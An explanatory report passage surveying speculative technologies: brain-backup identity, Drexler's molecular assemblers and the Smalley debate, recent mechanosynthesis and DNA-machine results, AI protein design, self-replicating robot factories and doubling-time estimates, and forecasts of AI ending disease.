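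Derek Parfit was more sceptical. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that once we know all the facts about how the copy is connected to the original, there may be no further fact about whether they are the same person. He thought that the connection is what matters and that people care too much about identity. Other sceptics doubt that software could be conscious at all. If they are right, the backup would preserve nobody's experience. Interviewing the copy could not settle these disputes, because a faithful copy would insist that it was the original whichever view was correct.

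For research, it doesn't matter whether the copy is the same person as the original, as long as it can do the work. But it can't start until someone is able to run it. If that happens in 2125, the neuroscientists' median estimate, the copy of a physicist preserved in 2026 would first have to learn a century of physics.

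## Building with molecular machines

Molecular manufacturing would use molecular machines to build objects by guiding molecules into place, one chemical reaction at a time. Such machines might also repair a chemically preserved brain, without the need to emulate it. Researchers can now add or remove single atoms at chosen sites with high reliability, and others have built simple machines from DNA and protein. But nobody has built an artificial machine that copies itself from simple chemicals, as a bacterium does.

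### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Most products sold as nanotechnology are materials or particles smaller than about 100 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as the mineral grains in some sunscreens. These can be useful, but they are not machines that build things.

In an open letter of April 2003, the engineer Eric Drexler wrote that he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for technologies based on molecular assemblers, which would position reactive molecules with atomic precision. The word then came to mean mainly research on small materials, much of it funded from 2001 by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar US programme. Progress in that research, such as better sunscreens, is therefore not evidence of progress towards assemblers. Drexler now prefers the term "atomically precise manufacturing", which notes published by Open Philanthropy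 (2015) treat as roughly the same thing as the older "molecular manufacturing".

### From replicators to factories

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and chemists choose ingredients and temperatures that favour the reaction they want. In mechanosynthesis, a machine presses a reactive molecule against a chosen site so that a bond forms only there. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes Drexler's statement that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

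Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described assemblers that copy themselves while floating in a bottle of chemicals. Drexler estimated that such a replicator, including its arms and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he allowed a billion to be safe. Adding a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

Drexler later replaced the free-floating replicators with factories, in which arms fixed in place make small blocks, larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on up to the finished product. If each block were made from a thousand smaller pieces, ten stages would be enough to build a car from molecules, because 1,000^10 is 10^30, more than the number of atoms in a car. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, describes a desktop factory that would make complex products in hours or days.

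A desktop factory could not spread through the environment, since it would depend on its owner for chemicals and power. But building one would still require an exponential process. Making a kilogram of carbon parts an hour would take about 14 quadrillion arms, each placing a million atoms a second. Nobody could make that many arms one at a time, so small factories would have to build the parts of larger ones.

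### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

A replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also copied itself, the population would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2^36, or about 69 billion, in the same time.

If the 69 billion replicators were made of carbon, they would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams in total. If nothing slowed their replication, the growing population would weigh a kilogram five and a half hours later.

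Feedstock would probably run out first. The replicators could use only the molecules they were designed to handle, and Drexler pointed out that the bottle would run dry. Copying also takes energy and gives off heat. In one mechanosynthesis experiment described below, the reaction releases about 2 electronvolts for each atom moved. If every atom in a replicator released that much, a kilogram of replicators copying at full speed would give off 16 kilowatts, enough to bring a litre of water to the boil in about 20 seconds.

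Copying errors would slow growth even in a small bottle. If an arm misplaced one atom in a billion and any misplaced atom ruined the copy, only 37% of copies would work. The population would then grow by 37% each period instead of doubling, reaching about 79,000 replicators after ten hours instead of 69 billion. A good design would tolerate some mistakes, as bacteria do, but it would need spare parts or ways of checking its work, and the billion-atom estimate would have to include those too.

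Bacteria solve all these problems and can still divide in about 20 minutes, so the problems don't make replicators impossible. But even perfect replicators would only multiply at a steady rate unless someone or something kept improving the design.

### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, attacked the idea of molecular assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. He accepted that self-copying would solve this problem, so he concentrated on arguing that assemblers could not work.

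Richard Smalley argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute. His "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms in a tiny space, and an assembler could not fit in enough fingers to control them all. His "sticky fingers" objection was that atoms would bond to the fingers and could not be released.

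Drexler replied that his assemblers had no fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule by an ordinary chemical bond, and the shapes and bond strengths on each side would determine which atoms moved. He pointed to the ribosome, which makes proteins in every living cell, as proof that molecular machines can build according to a plan. This was a good answer to the objection that an assembler would need a finger for every atom, but it left open whether a tool would reliably release what it held.

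Smalley changed his argument in an exchange of letters with Drexler, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, published in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react, because the surrounding atoms must also move in the right way. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, can arrange this, but he said they need water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes and that computers and conveyors would control the reactions.

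Smalley's claim about water was weak. Chemists routinely run controlled reactions in dry solvents, and some enzymes work in them too. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse that argument. Smalley's objection about the surrounding atoms was stronger. Drexler had detailed calculations, but he could not cite a machine that had built anything by mechanosynthesis.

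In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson wrote that little in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) was likely to be very wrong, but criticised him for going well beyond physical science elsewhere. A US National Research Council committee concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that people could calculate the theoretical performance of molecular machine systems, but that nobody could reliably predict the reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies they would eventually achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

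Kurzweil was much more confident. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), he predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment, overcome disease and extend life.

### Placing atoms with a microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them, which changes with the width of the gap. Physicists at IBM used one to push xenon atoms around on nickel in 1989. Others later made transistors based on a single atom by using such microscopes to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon and letting phosphorus attach at the bare spots.

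These methods offer limited control over chemical bonds, partly because the exact shape of the tip is usually unknown. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, avoided this problem by reversing the microscope's usual arrangement. The moving part is a silicon chip with a flat, clean crystal at its end, and tall molecules on the surface below act as the tips. Each molecule can both image the chip and react with it. The company's researchers include Freitas and Merkle, who had worked on the theory for decades.

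To place carbon, the team first removes two hydrogen atoms from chosen sites on the chip, leaving two reactive spots. They then use a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from one of the molecules, exposing a pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they lower the chip towards the molecule, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper on each attempt and taking an image after each one. Eventually the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip away, the pair breaks off from the rest of the molecule and stays on the chip.

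*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X, and to stack second pairs on existing ones to make chains of four atoms. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes work on bare silicon, where the same tool sometimes pulled out a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind.

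| Operation | Successes |
|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 (100%) |

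Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a cryonics website, argues that these results strongly support Drexler and reduce the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections to design problems. That is right for the reactions tested. The bonds formed in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and preparing the surface raised the success rate for carbon from 54% to 93%. Changing one atom in the tool's core and shortening its legs made it remove silicon reliably.

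Smalley's concern about crowding remains, though. On prepared silicon, the success rate for carbon steps was lowest when the team built one four-carbon chain next to another. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool or the new chain may sometimes bond to the neighbouring chain. Crowding would be greater in a solid object, where almost every atom has neighbours on all sides.

The error rates are also far too high for large structures. The four carbon steps in the table would all succeed in a row about 70% of the time. Even 163 successes without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. Blue and colleagues did, however, correct one error by finding and removing an unwanted silicon atom. This is a promising start because a machine that can find and fix its mistakes does not need perfect steps.

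Speed is a bigger problem. Even at one atom a second, which is much faster than a procedure that pauses to take images, a billion-atom replicator would take 32 years to build. The work also needs an ultra-high vacuum and a temperature of 4 kelvin, or 77 kelvin for the tool that removes silicon. Each molecular tool is used up after one reaction, and chemists make new ones by ordinary methods, so CBN's products don't yet help build the next generation of tools.

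Almost all of this evidence comes from one company, which has commercial reasons for optimism and keeps the data behind the silicon work private. Work elsewhere supports parts of it. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) describes using a microscope tip at about 5 kelvin to flip a single pair of silicon atoms like a switch. Automation could make such work faster. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules.

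Some companies use similar language for much coarser work. Atomic Machines, a California startup with $250 million in funding, calls its system the Matter Compiler. It makes tiny devices with features a few thousandths of a millimetre across, according to The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay*. A cube of silicon one thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 50 billion atoms, so the system is precise but does not build things atom by atom.

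### Machines made of DNA

Another way to build molecular machines, borrowed from biology, is to design molecules that assemble themselves. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) introduced DNA origami. He mixed one long strand of DNA with more than 200 short ones, each designed to stick to particular parts of it. When he heated and cooled the mixture, the short strands pulled the long one into a chosen shape about 100 nm across. Billions of copies can form at once in a single test tube, so DNA origami avoids the microscope's problem of working one atom at a time.

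DNA robots can move, but many are slow. In 2017 another Caltech team built one that walks at random across an origami surface, picks up two kinds of molecules and drops each kind in a separate place. It took about a day to sort six molecules. A year later, researchers in Munich used electric fields to swing a 25 nm DNA arm in milliseconds, though equipment outside the molecule controlled the arm.

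DNA structures can also copy themselves, in a limited sense. In 2017 Paul Chaikin, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues at New York University made small rafts of DNA origami that act as templates. Loose tiles stick to matching places on a raft, ultraviolet light joins them into a new raft, and heat separates the two. After 24 cycles one raft had produced more than 7 million, an increase of about 93% per cycle. In 2023 some of the same researchers reported a DNA robot about 100 nm in size that could grip parts, position them, join them and let go, and could also copy itself.

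These self-copying DNA structures are the closest anyone has come to Drexler's replicator, but the researchers supplied finished DNA parts and controlled every copying cycle with heat and light. Drexler's machine would have to make its own parts from simple chemicals. DNA structures are also soft, and the positions of their parts vary by far more than the width of an atom.

### Designing proteins

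Proteins are better materials for machines than DNA because they can catalyse reactions and hold atoms in exact arrangements. In 1981, before he wrote about assemblers made of harder materials, Drexler proposed designing proteins as a first step towards molecular manufacturing. A bacterial ribosome builds proteins from amino acids, adding up to about 20 each second. That is roughly 300 atoms a second, about 3,000 times slower than Drexler's arm. The ribosome makes a mistake about once in several thousand additions. Bacteria grow quickly because they run tens of thousands of ribosomes at once.

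A ribosome can make almost any protein if it has the right gene, so the hard part is knowing which sequence of amino acids will fold into a useful shape. Specialised AI models have made this much easier since about 2020. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, showed that general-purpose models can do part of the work by reasoning and writing code.

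OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked it for the shapes of small proteins that would attach to them. A specialised model then chose the amino acids, and others helped pick candidates for the laboratory. In further experiments GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself or redesigned existing antibodies. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results:

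| What GPT-6.2 designed | Designs that bound to their target |
|---|---|
| New shapes, for five targets | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| New sequences for known binders of the protein MDM2 | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| The same for VEGF-A | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| The same for PD-1 | 8 of 59 (14%) |
| Sequences for three entirely new shapes | 14 of 107 (13%) |
| New gripping loops for six small antibodies | 128 of 182 (70%) |
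| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 179 of 272 (66%) |

The model did best when it started from a protein that already worked. Of the 35 successes among the new shapes, 18 were for one target and only one was for the hardest. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier study of the specialised model RFdiffusion reported higher success rates, although the two studies may have filtered candidates and defined binding differently.

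UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is a new protein shape for which the model wrote two working sequences that differed at 44 positions. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI* reports that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to stay ahead on most individual tasks.

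A protein that binds to a target may be useful as a drug, but a machine also has to move or change something. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported designed proteins that assemble into an axle and a rotor. Random thermal motion turned the parts, and they had no fuel to drive them in one direction. A motor is harder to design than a protein that binds, and a protein machine that builds a better protein machine is even harder to design.

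### Robots in the blood

Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s and early 2040s, robots the size of blood cells will link the brain to the cloud and then copy its memories. These predictions depend on molecular manufacturing. In his 2005 book he also described Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, the respirocyte, a pressurised sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide that would carry far more oxygen than a natural cell. Kurzweil wrote that with enough of them, a person could sprint for 15 minutes without taking a breath.

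The medical devices now called nanorobots are much simpler. In 2018 researchers in China and Arizona injected mice with DNA tubes that carried a clotting protein. The tubes opened on contact with a molecule found on tumour blood vessels, and the clots cut off the tumours' blood supply. In 2024 a team at Sweden's Karolinska Institute reported a DNA device that exposes a cell-killing pattern only in acidic surroundings, which are common in tumours. It slowed tumour growth in mice by up to 70%. A team in Barcelona shrank bladder tumours in mice by about 90% with particles that carry a radioactive drug and propel themselves using urea from urine.

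These devices are impressive treatments in mice, but each responds to only one or two chemical conditions. None has a computer, exchanges signals with the outside world or can go where a doctor directs it.

Doctors can steer larger devices. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich used magnets to guide a drug-carrying capsule, more than a hundred times as wide as a red blood cell, through the blood vessels of pigs. The best-established example in people is a camera the size of a large pill, which patients swallow and doctors move around the stomach with a magnet. In a Chinese trial with 350 patients, its findings agreed with those of an ordinary gastroscope 93% of the time.

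Kurzweil's robots would need to be small enough to work where the DNA devices do, and to carry their own sensors, computer, power supply and transmitter. In December 2025, researchers from Pennsylvania and Michigan announced the smallest robots with an onboard computer, which measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres. These robots are powered by light and swim in a dish. Each has about 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell.

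Atom-by-atom construction is even further from producing a respirocyte, which Freitas estimated would contain 18 billion atoms, each in its planned position. CBN's largest carbon pattern contains 18 atoms. For even one respirocyte to be built by the end of 2039, the number of atoms in the largest structure would have to double about every five months.

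## Robots that build more robots

Robots of ordinary size might also build copies of themselves, without having to place single atoms. If AI did the thinking in an economy, physical labour would limit how fast that economy could grow. Robots that built more robots, and the factories and power stations to support them, could lift that limit. Factories now use about five million industrial robots, but nobody has built a set of machines that can copy itself from raw materials.

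### From a sea of spare parts to a factory on the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes an informal design for a self-reproducing machine from John von Neumann's work on automata. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

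In this design, the machine uses the tape once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself. This answers an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a description of itself, which would need a description of the description, and so on forever.

The design leaves out where the parts come from. Reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The real problem, which engineers call closure, is whether a system can supply all the materials, parts and assembly methods it needs.

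In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team tried to design a factory with complete closure for the Moon, where human workers would be expensive and in danger. The factory would start as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into elements, and other machines would cast and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would be 120 metres across and use 1.7 megawatts, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, and seven of its 100 tons would be equipment for making computer chips. If the factory doubled in size every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years.

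The team assumed the one-year doubling time and did not derive it. Another group expected a machine shop on the Moon to copy itself, its chemical plant and its launcher in 90 days (Space Studies Institute, *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*).

Earlier designs had assumed closure of 90–96% at most, and even a small gap requires large imports as the factory grows. If Earth had to supply 4% of the mass of every copy, ten doublings would require about 4,100 tons of imports, 41 times the mass of the seed.

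The journal article *Advanced automation for space missions* says the study examined what technology would make such missions feasible by the end of the century. Its outlook for Earth is more cautious. It describes an industrial nation as an "organism" of people and machines that already reproduces itself, with machines taking over more and more of the work. But according to the article, people were very unlikely to drop out of the process soon, and it was an open question whether full automation would ever pay.

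### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note for Forethought, argues that advanced AI would change this. At first, AI would direct human workers, watching through cameras and microphones and telling each person how to do the job better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more and better robot factories. In the last stage, molecular machines would take over, because smaller things are faster to build.

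A large group of factories would together reproduce their own machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, whereas making millions of robots takes years. The robots could still speed up the AI feedback loop later by building chip factories and power stations.

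### How fast a stock of robots could double

Suppose that in a year a robot does work worth k times the full cost of another robot, including that robot's share of the supporting factories and energy. If all of this work goes into making more robots, the stock N grows according to

dN/dt = kN,

and doubles every ln 2 / k years, or about 0.69 / k. The values of k in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

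| k | Doubling time | What 1,000 robots become in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 2,700 |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 148,000 |
| 5 | 7 weeks | 72 trillion |

Real growth would be slower, because robots wear out and their owners would also use them for other work. If a tenth of the robots broke down every year, the doubling time in the first row would rise to seven years. The doubling time in the second row would also rise to about seven years if only a tenth of the robots' work went into making more robots.

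On the other hand, k rises as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar collected figures on how many times production has to double before costs halve. Costs halve after about three doublings in the economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips, and they guess between one and five for robots. If the figure for robots is three and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and the equation gives an infinite number of robots in less than five years, though in reality a shortage of something would prevent that.

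*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses why the case for a self-improving loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One possible reason is that AI software that does its own research improves at an accelerating rate only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Robots that copied themselves would multiply at a steady rate even without new ideas, so any fall in costs would make their growth accelerate.

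### Estimates of the first doubling and the fastest

Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. Their preferred method starts from US factories, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, or about $0.48 per dollar of capital. If such factories made only more factories, they would take about two years to produce their own value, or 17 months to double if every new factory started work immediately.

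Robots would have to replace the human workers who contribute much of that value, but automated factories could also run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Nobody has measured that factor. One of their appendices ends with a longer estimate of "a few years".

The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. The estimate rises to between one and two years because new factories must be built quickly, then falls to about one year because AI labour is cheap. This method is weaker than the first because it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would probably fall once robots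 were plentiful.

Published doubling times for self-copying machines range from a year to minutes. Of those below, only Davidson and Hadshar's is meant as a limit on how fast doubling could become:

| Source of the figure | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year | assumption |
| Space Studies Institute | 90 days | output of a planned chemical plant |
| Davidson and Hadshar, upper limit | days or weeks | fruit flies and rats |
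| Drexler's molecular replicator | 17 minutes | calculated speed of a molecular arm |

Davidson and Hadshar exclude bacteria because they are too simple to build complicated machines. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. A pair of fruit flies could in theory become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Both animals have brains, so fairly complex things can reproduce at these speeds.

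But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine uses ready-made spare parts. A robot economy would have to start from ore and copy its mines, smelters and chip factories too. Plants are a better comparison, since they build themselves from air, water, minerals and sunlight. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in about two days. But duckweed builds itself with molecular machinery, so it helps only the last stage of the argument for very fast doubling and is little evidence about robots made of steel and copper.

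Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolated the fall in costs. They calculated that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about 12,000 per person. At that scale, the doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one and less than a second on the aggressive one. No factory could build a robot in less than a second, so a cost trend cannot hold over such a range.

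### The robots of 2026

The stock of industrial robots grows far more slowly than this. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports a 9% rise in 2025, to more than twice the total of seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, and the federation expects 806,000 in 2029. China's stock grew faster, from one million in 2021 to two million in 2024, according to China Daily. These rates depend mainly on how many robots people choose to buy, so they don't measure how fast robots could multiply if they were used mainly to build more robots.

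Most industrial robots do narrow work. Of new robots, 59% handle parts or tend machines and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

Humanoid robots attract more attention because they could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional use in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Bank of America had forecast 18,000 humanoid shipments for that year and that Tesla had planned to make 5,000.

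Humanoid robot shipments rose sharply in 2026, but estimates differ widely. For the first half of the year, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two estimates of the world total, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites the head of another Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments above 40,000.

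The research firm Counterpoint, which made the 22,000 estimate, counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 for the whole year. To reach that, companies would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

Few of these robots make anything. Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the recent growth, and factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). In 2025 many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted AI training data. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen humanoids per plant, the federation's secretary general said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

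Price is no longer the main obstacle. The Chinese company AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 on revenue of about $300 million (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026), so its average price was at most about $31,000. Industrial robots cost roughly the same, if the $16.7 billion market value in the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024. At that price, a humanoid that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in under seven weeks, and carmakers would be buying thousands if such a robot existed.

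### Reliability, and how much robots make themselves

The number of robots one person can look after depends on how long each robot works before it needs help, which shipment counts don't measure. If each rescue takes five minutes, one person can look after at most 12 robots that get stuck once an hour, or 1,200 that get stuck once every hundred hours. Most humanoids are still confined to specialised uses and often need a person to operate them remotely, according to LiveNews.co.nz. Helping to build a new kind of factory would be harder for a robot than a routine job such as greeting visitors, because it would keep meeting objects it had never handled.

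The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robots to help build robots for decades, but people still do part of the work, and the chips, magnets and bearings come from long supply chains that employ many more people. The remaining human labour limits how far production can grow. If a new robot took 100 hours of human labour and automation cut that to four, the same workforce could make 25 times as many robots. With the same workforce, production could then grow further only if the remaining four hours shrank too.

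Robots are also only a small part of what would have to be copied. At $31,000 each, replacing all five million industrial robots would cost about $155 billion, less than 3% of the value of the physical capital in US manufacturing alone. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some factories or infrastructure could slow the whole loop if they did not get cheaper as quickly as robots.

### What could slow the loop down

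Training data for robots is scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded on a similar scale how hard people grip things or how they recover when something slips. Robots can collect such recordings as they work, so the shortage should ease as their numbers grow. However, data from robots working as tour guides will not help much in teaching robots to assemble motors.

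Hands are another weak point, because they need many small motors and a good sense of touch. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, a company spun off from AgiBot has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots, and has launched a hand with touch sensing across its whole surface. The figures come from the company and don't measure how well the hands perform over a day of work.

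The speed at which manufacturers could expand is more disputed. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd (2025) argued that once humanoids could do most physical work, companies could be making a billion of them a year within five years by converting car factories. This is plausible by weight, since a billion 80-kilogram robots would weigh 80 million tonnes, less than the cars and trucks the world already makes in a year. Todd assumed that costs would fall by about 20% with each doubling of production, and estimated that the robots would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run. A commenter on the LessWrong version guessed a shorter time, about one year after the arrival of superintelligence.

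A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots would take 10 to 20 years, and compared this with Waymo's driverless taxis, which work but will take years to spread. A humanoid's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to make, because it needs dozens of precise motorised joints that car factories don't produce. Musk has said that nearly all the parts of Tesla's humanoid are new and have no existing supply chain, according to the Bulgarian-language report *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

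Even the sceptic's timetable of 10 to 20 years requires rapid growth. Increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, so output would have to double every 7 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extrapolates recent trends to about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but describes this as much more speculative than its projections for drones and wheeled robots.

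Opening mines and getting permits also takes time. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or mined more, and that the human body shows what can be built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. The historical argument is weaker when applied to much faster growth, because the world economy has taken decades to double, which left time to open new mines. A mine often needs more than ten years to go from discovery to production.

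Once robots made up most of industry, doubling it in a year would mean issuing permits for as many new factories, mines and power stations in that year as already existed. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in less than a year, so determined governments can move quickly. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether the ability to approve construction quickly would give authoritarian states an advantage.

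Energy puts a physical limit on how fast robots could build more robots. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all its output went into making more panels rather than robots, the supply would take about eight months to double. Doubling it every week would require panels that generated the energy used to make them in ten days. The number of robots could grow faster for a time if they burned fuel or took electricity from other users. Thinner panels would also help, but a 36-fold improvement would require a very different way of making panels.

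## Ending disease with AI and biotechnology

Several prominent technologists expect AI to end most or all disease, some of them within about ten years. As with robot factories, some physical steps in medicine take time however good the planning is, because cells have to grow and patients have to get better or worse. By December 2026, AI had shortened the search for some new drugs by years, but it had not clearly improved the chance that a new drug works in patients.

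### What each forecast promises

Kurzweil expects computers to generate millions of possible treatments for every medical problem, test them all, and then run trials on "simulated humans". "That will be happening by 2030," he said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. That period would begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he meant millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He thought this could happen as early as 2026. He expected cures for most genetic disorders and a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He also expected Alzheimer's to become preventable, but warned that existing damage may be very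 hard to reverse. He predicted only better treatment for heart disease, diabetes and autoimmune disease.

In April 2025, *60 Minutes* asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether AI could end all disease. He said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", as quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2025). He was more cautious in his own post about the interview, where he wrote "perhaps one day", as reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*.

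Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set the oldest of these goals. In 2016, Zuckerberg wrote in *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases* that they wanted to help scientists "cure, prevent or manage" all diseases within their children's lifetime. In November 2025, he and Chan wrote in *An update from our founders* that their original goal was to "cure or prevent" all diseases, and that AI might make this possible "much sooner" than the end of the century.

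Ending disease is much harder than managing it. Medicine can already give people with HIV a nearly normal lifespan if they take daily pills, but it can't routinely cure them. Even a cure doesn't end a disease if it fails to reach patients. Antibiotics have cured tuberculosis for more than seventy years, yet the disease still kills over a million people a year. Amodei accepts that eradicating infections everywhere depends on reducing poverty as well as on biology.

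### Where a drug's years go

A drug has to pass through a series of stages before doctors can prescribe it, and AI has affected them very unevenly:

| Stage | What researchers do | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Find a molecule in the body that helps to cause the disease | Searches genetic and tissue data quickly, and has proposed new targets |
| Molecule | Design a drug that acts on the target | Has cut years to about 9–18 months, by companies' own figures |
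| Laboratory and animal tests | Look for harm and choose a dose | No reliable estimate of time saved |
| Phase 1 | Check safety in a small group of people | More drugs pass, but the trials are not known to be shorter |
| Phase 2 | Test whether the drug works in patients | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | Compare it with a placebo or an existing drug in a large group | Too few results to judge |
| Review | Regulators examine the evidence | No time saving demonstrated |

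Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, of which discovery takes 4. If AI made discovery instant, trials and regulatory review would still take 8 years, so the total would fall by a third. To make development ten times as fast, AI would also have to cut those 8 years to about 14 months.

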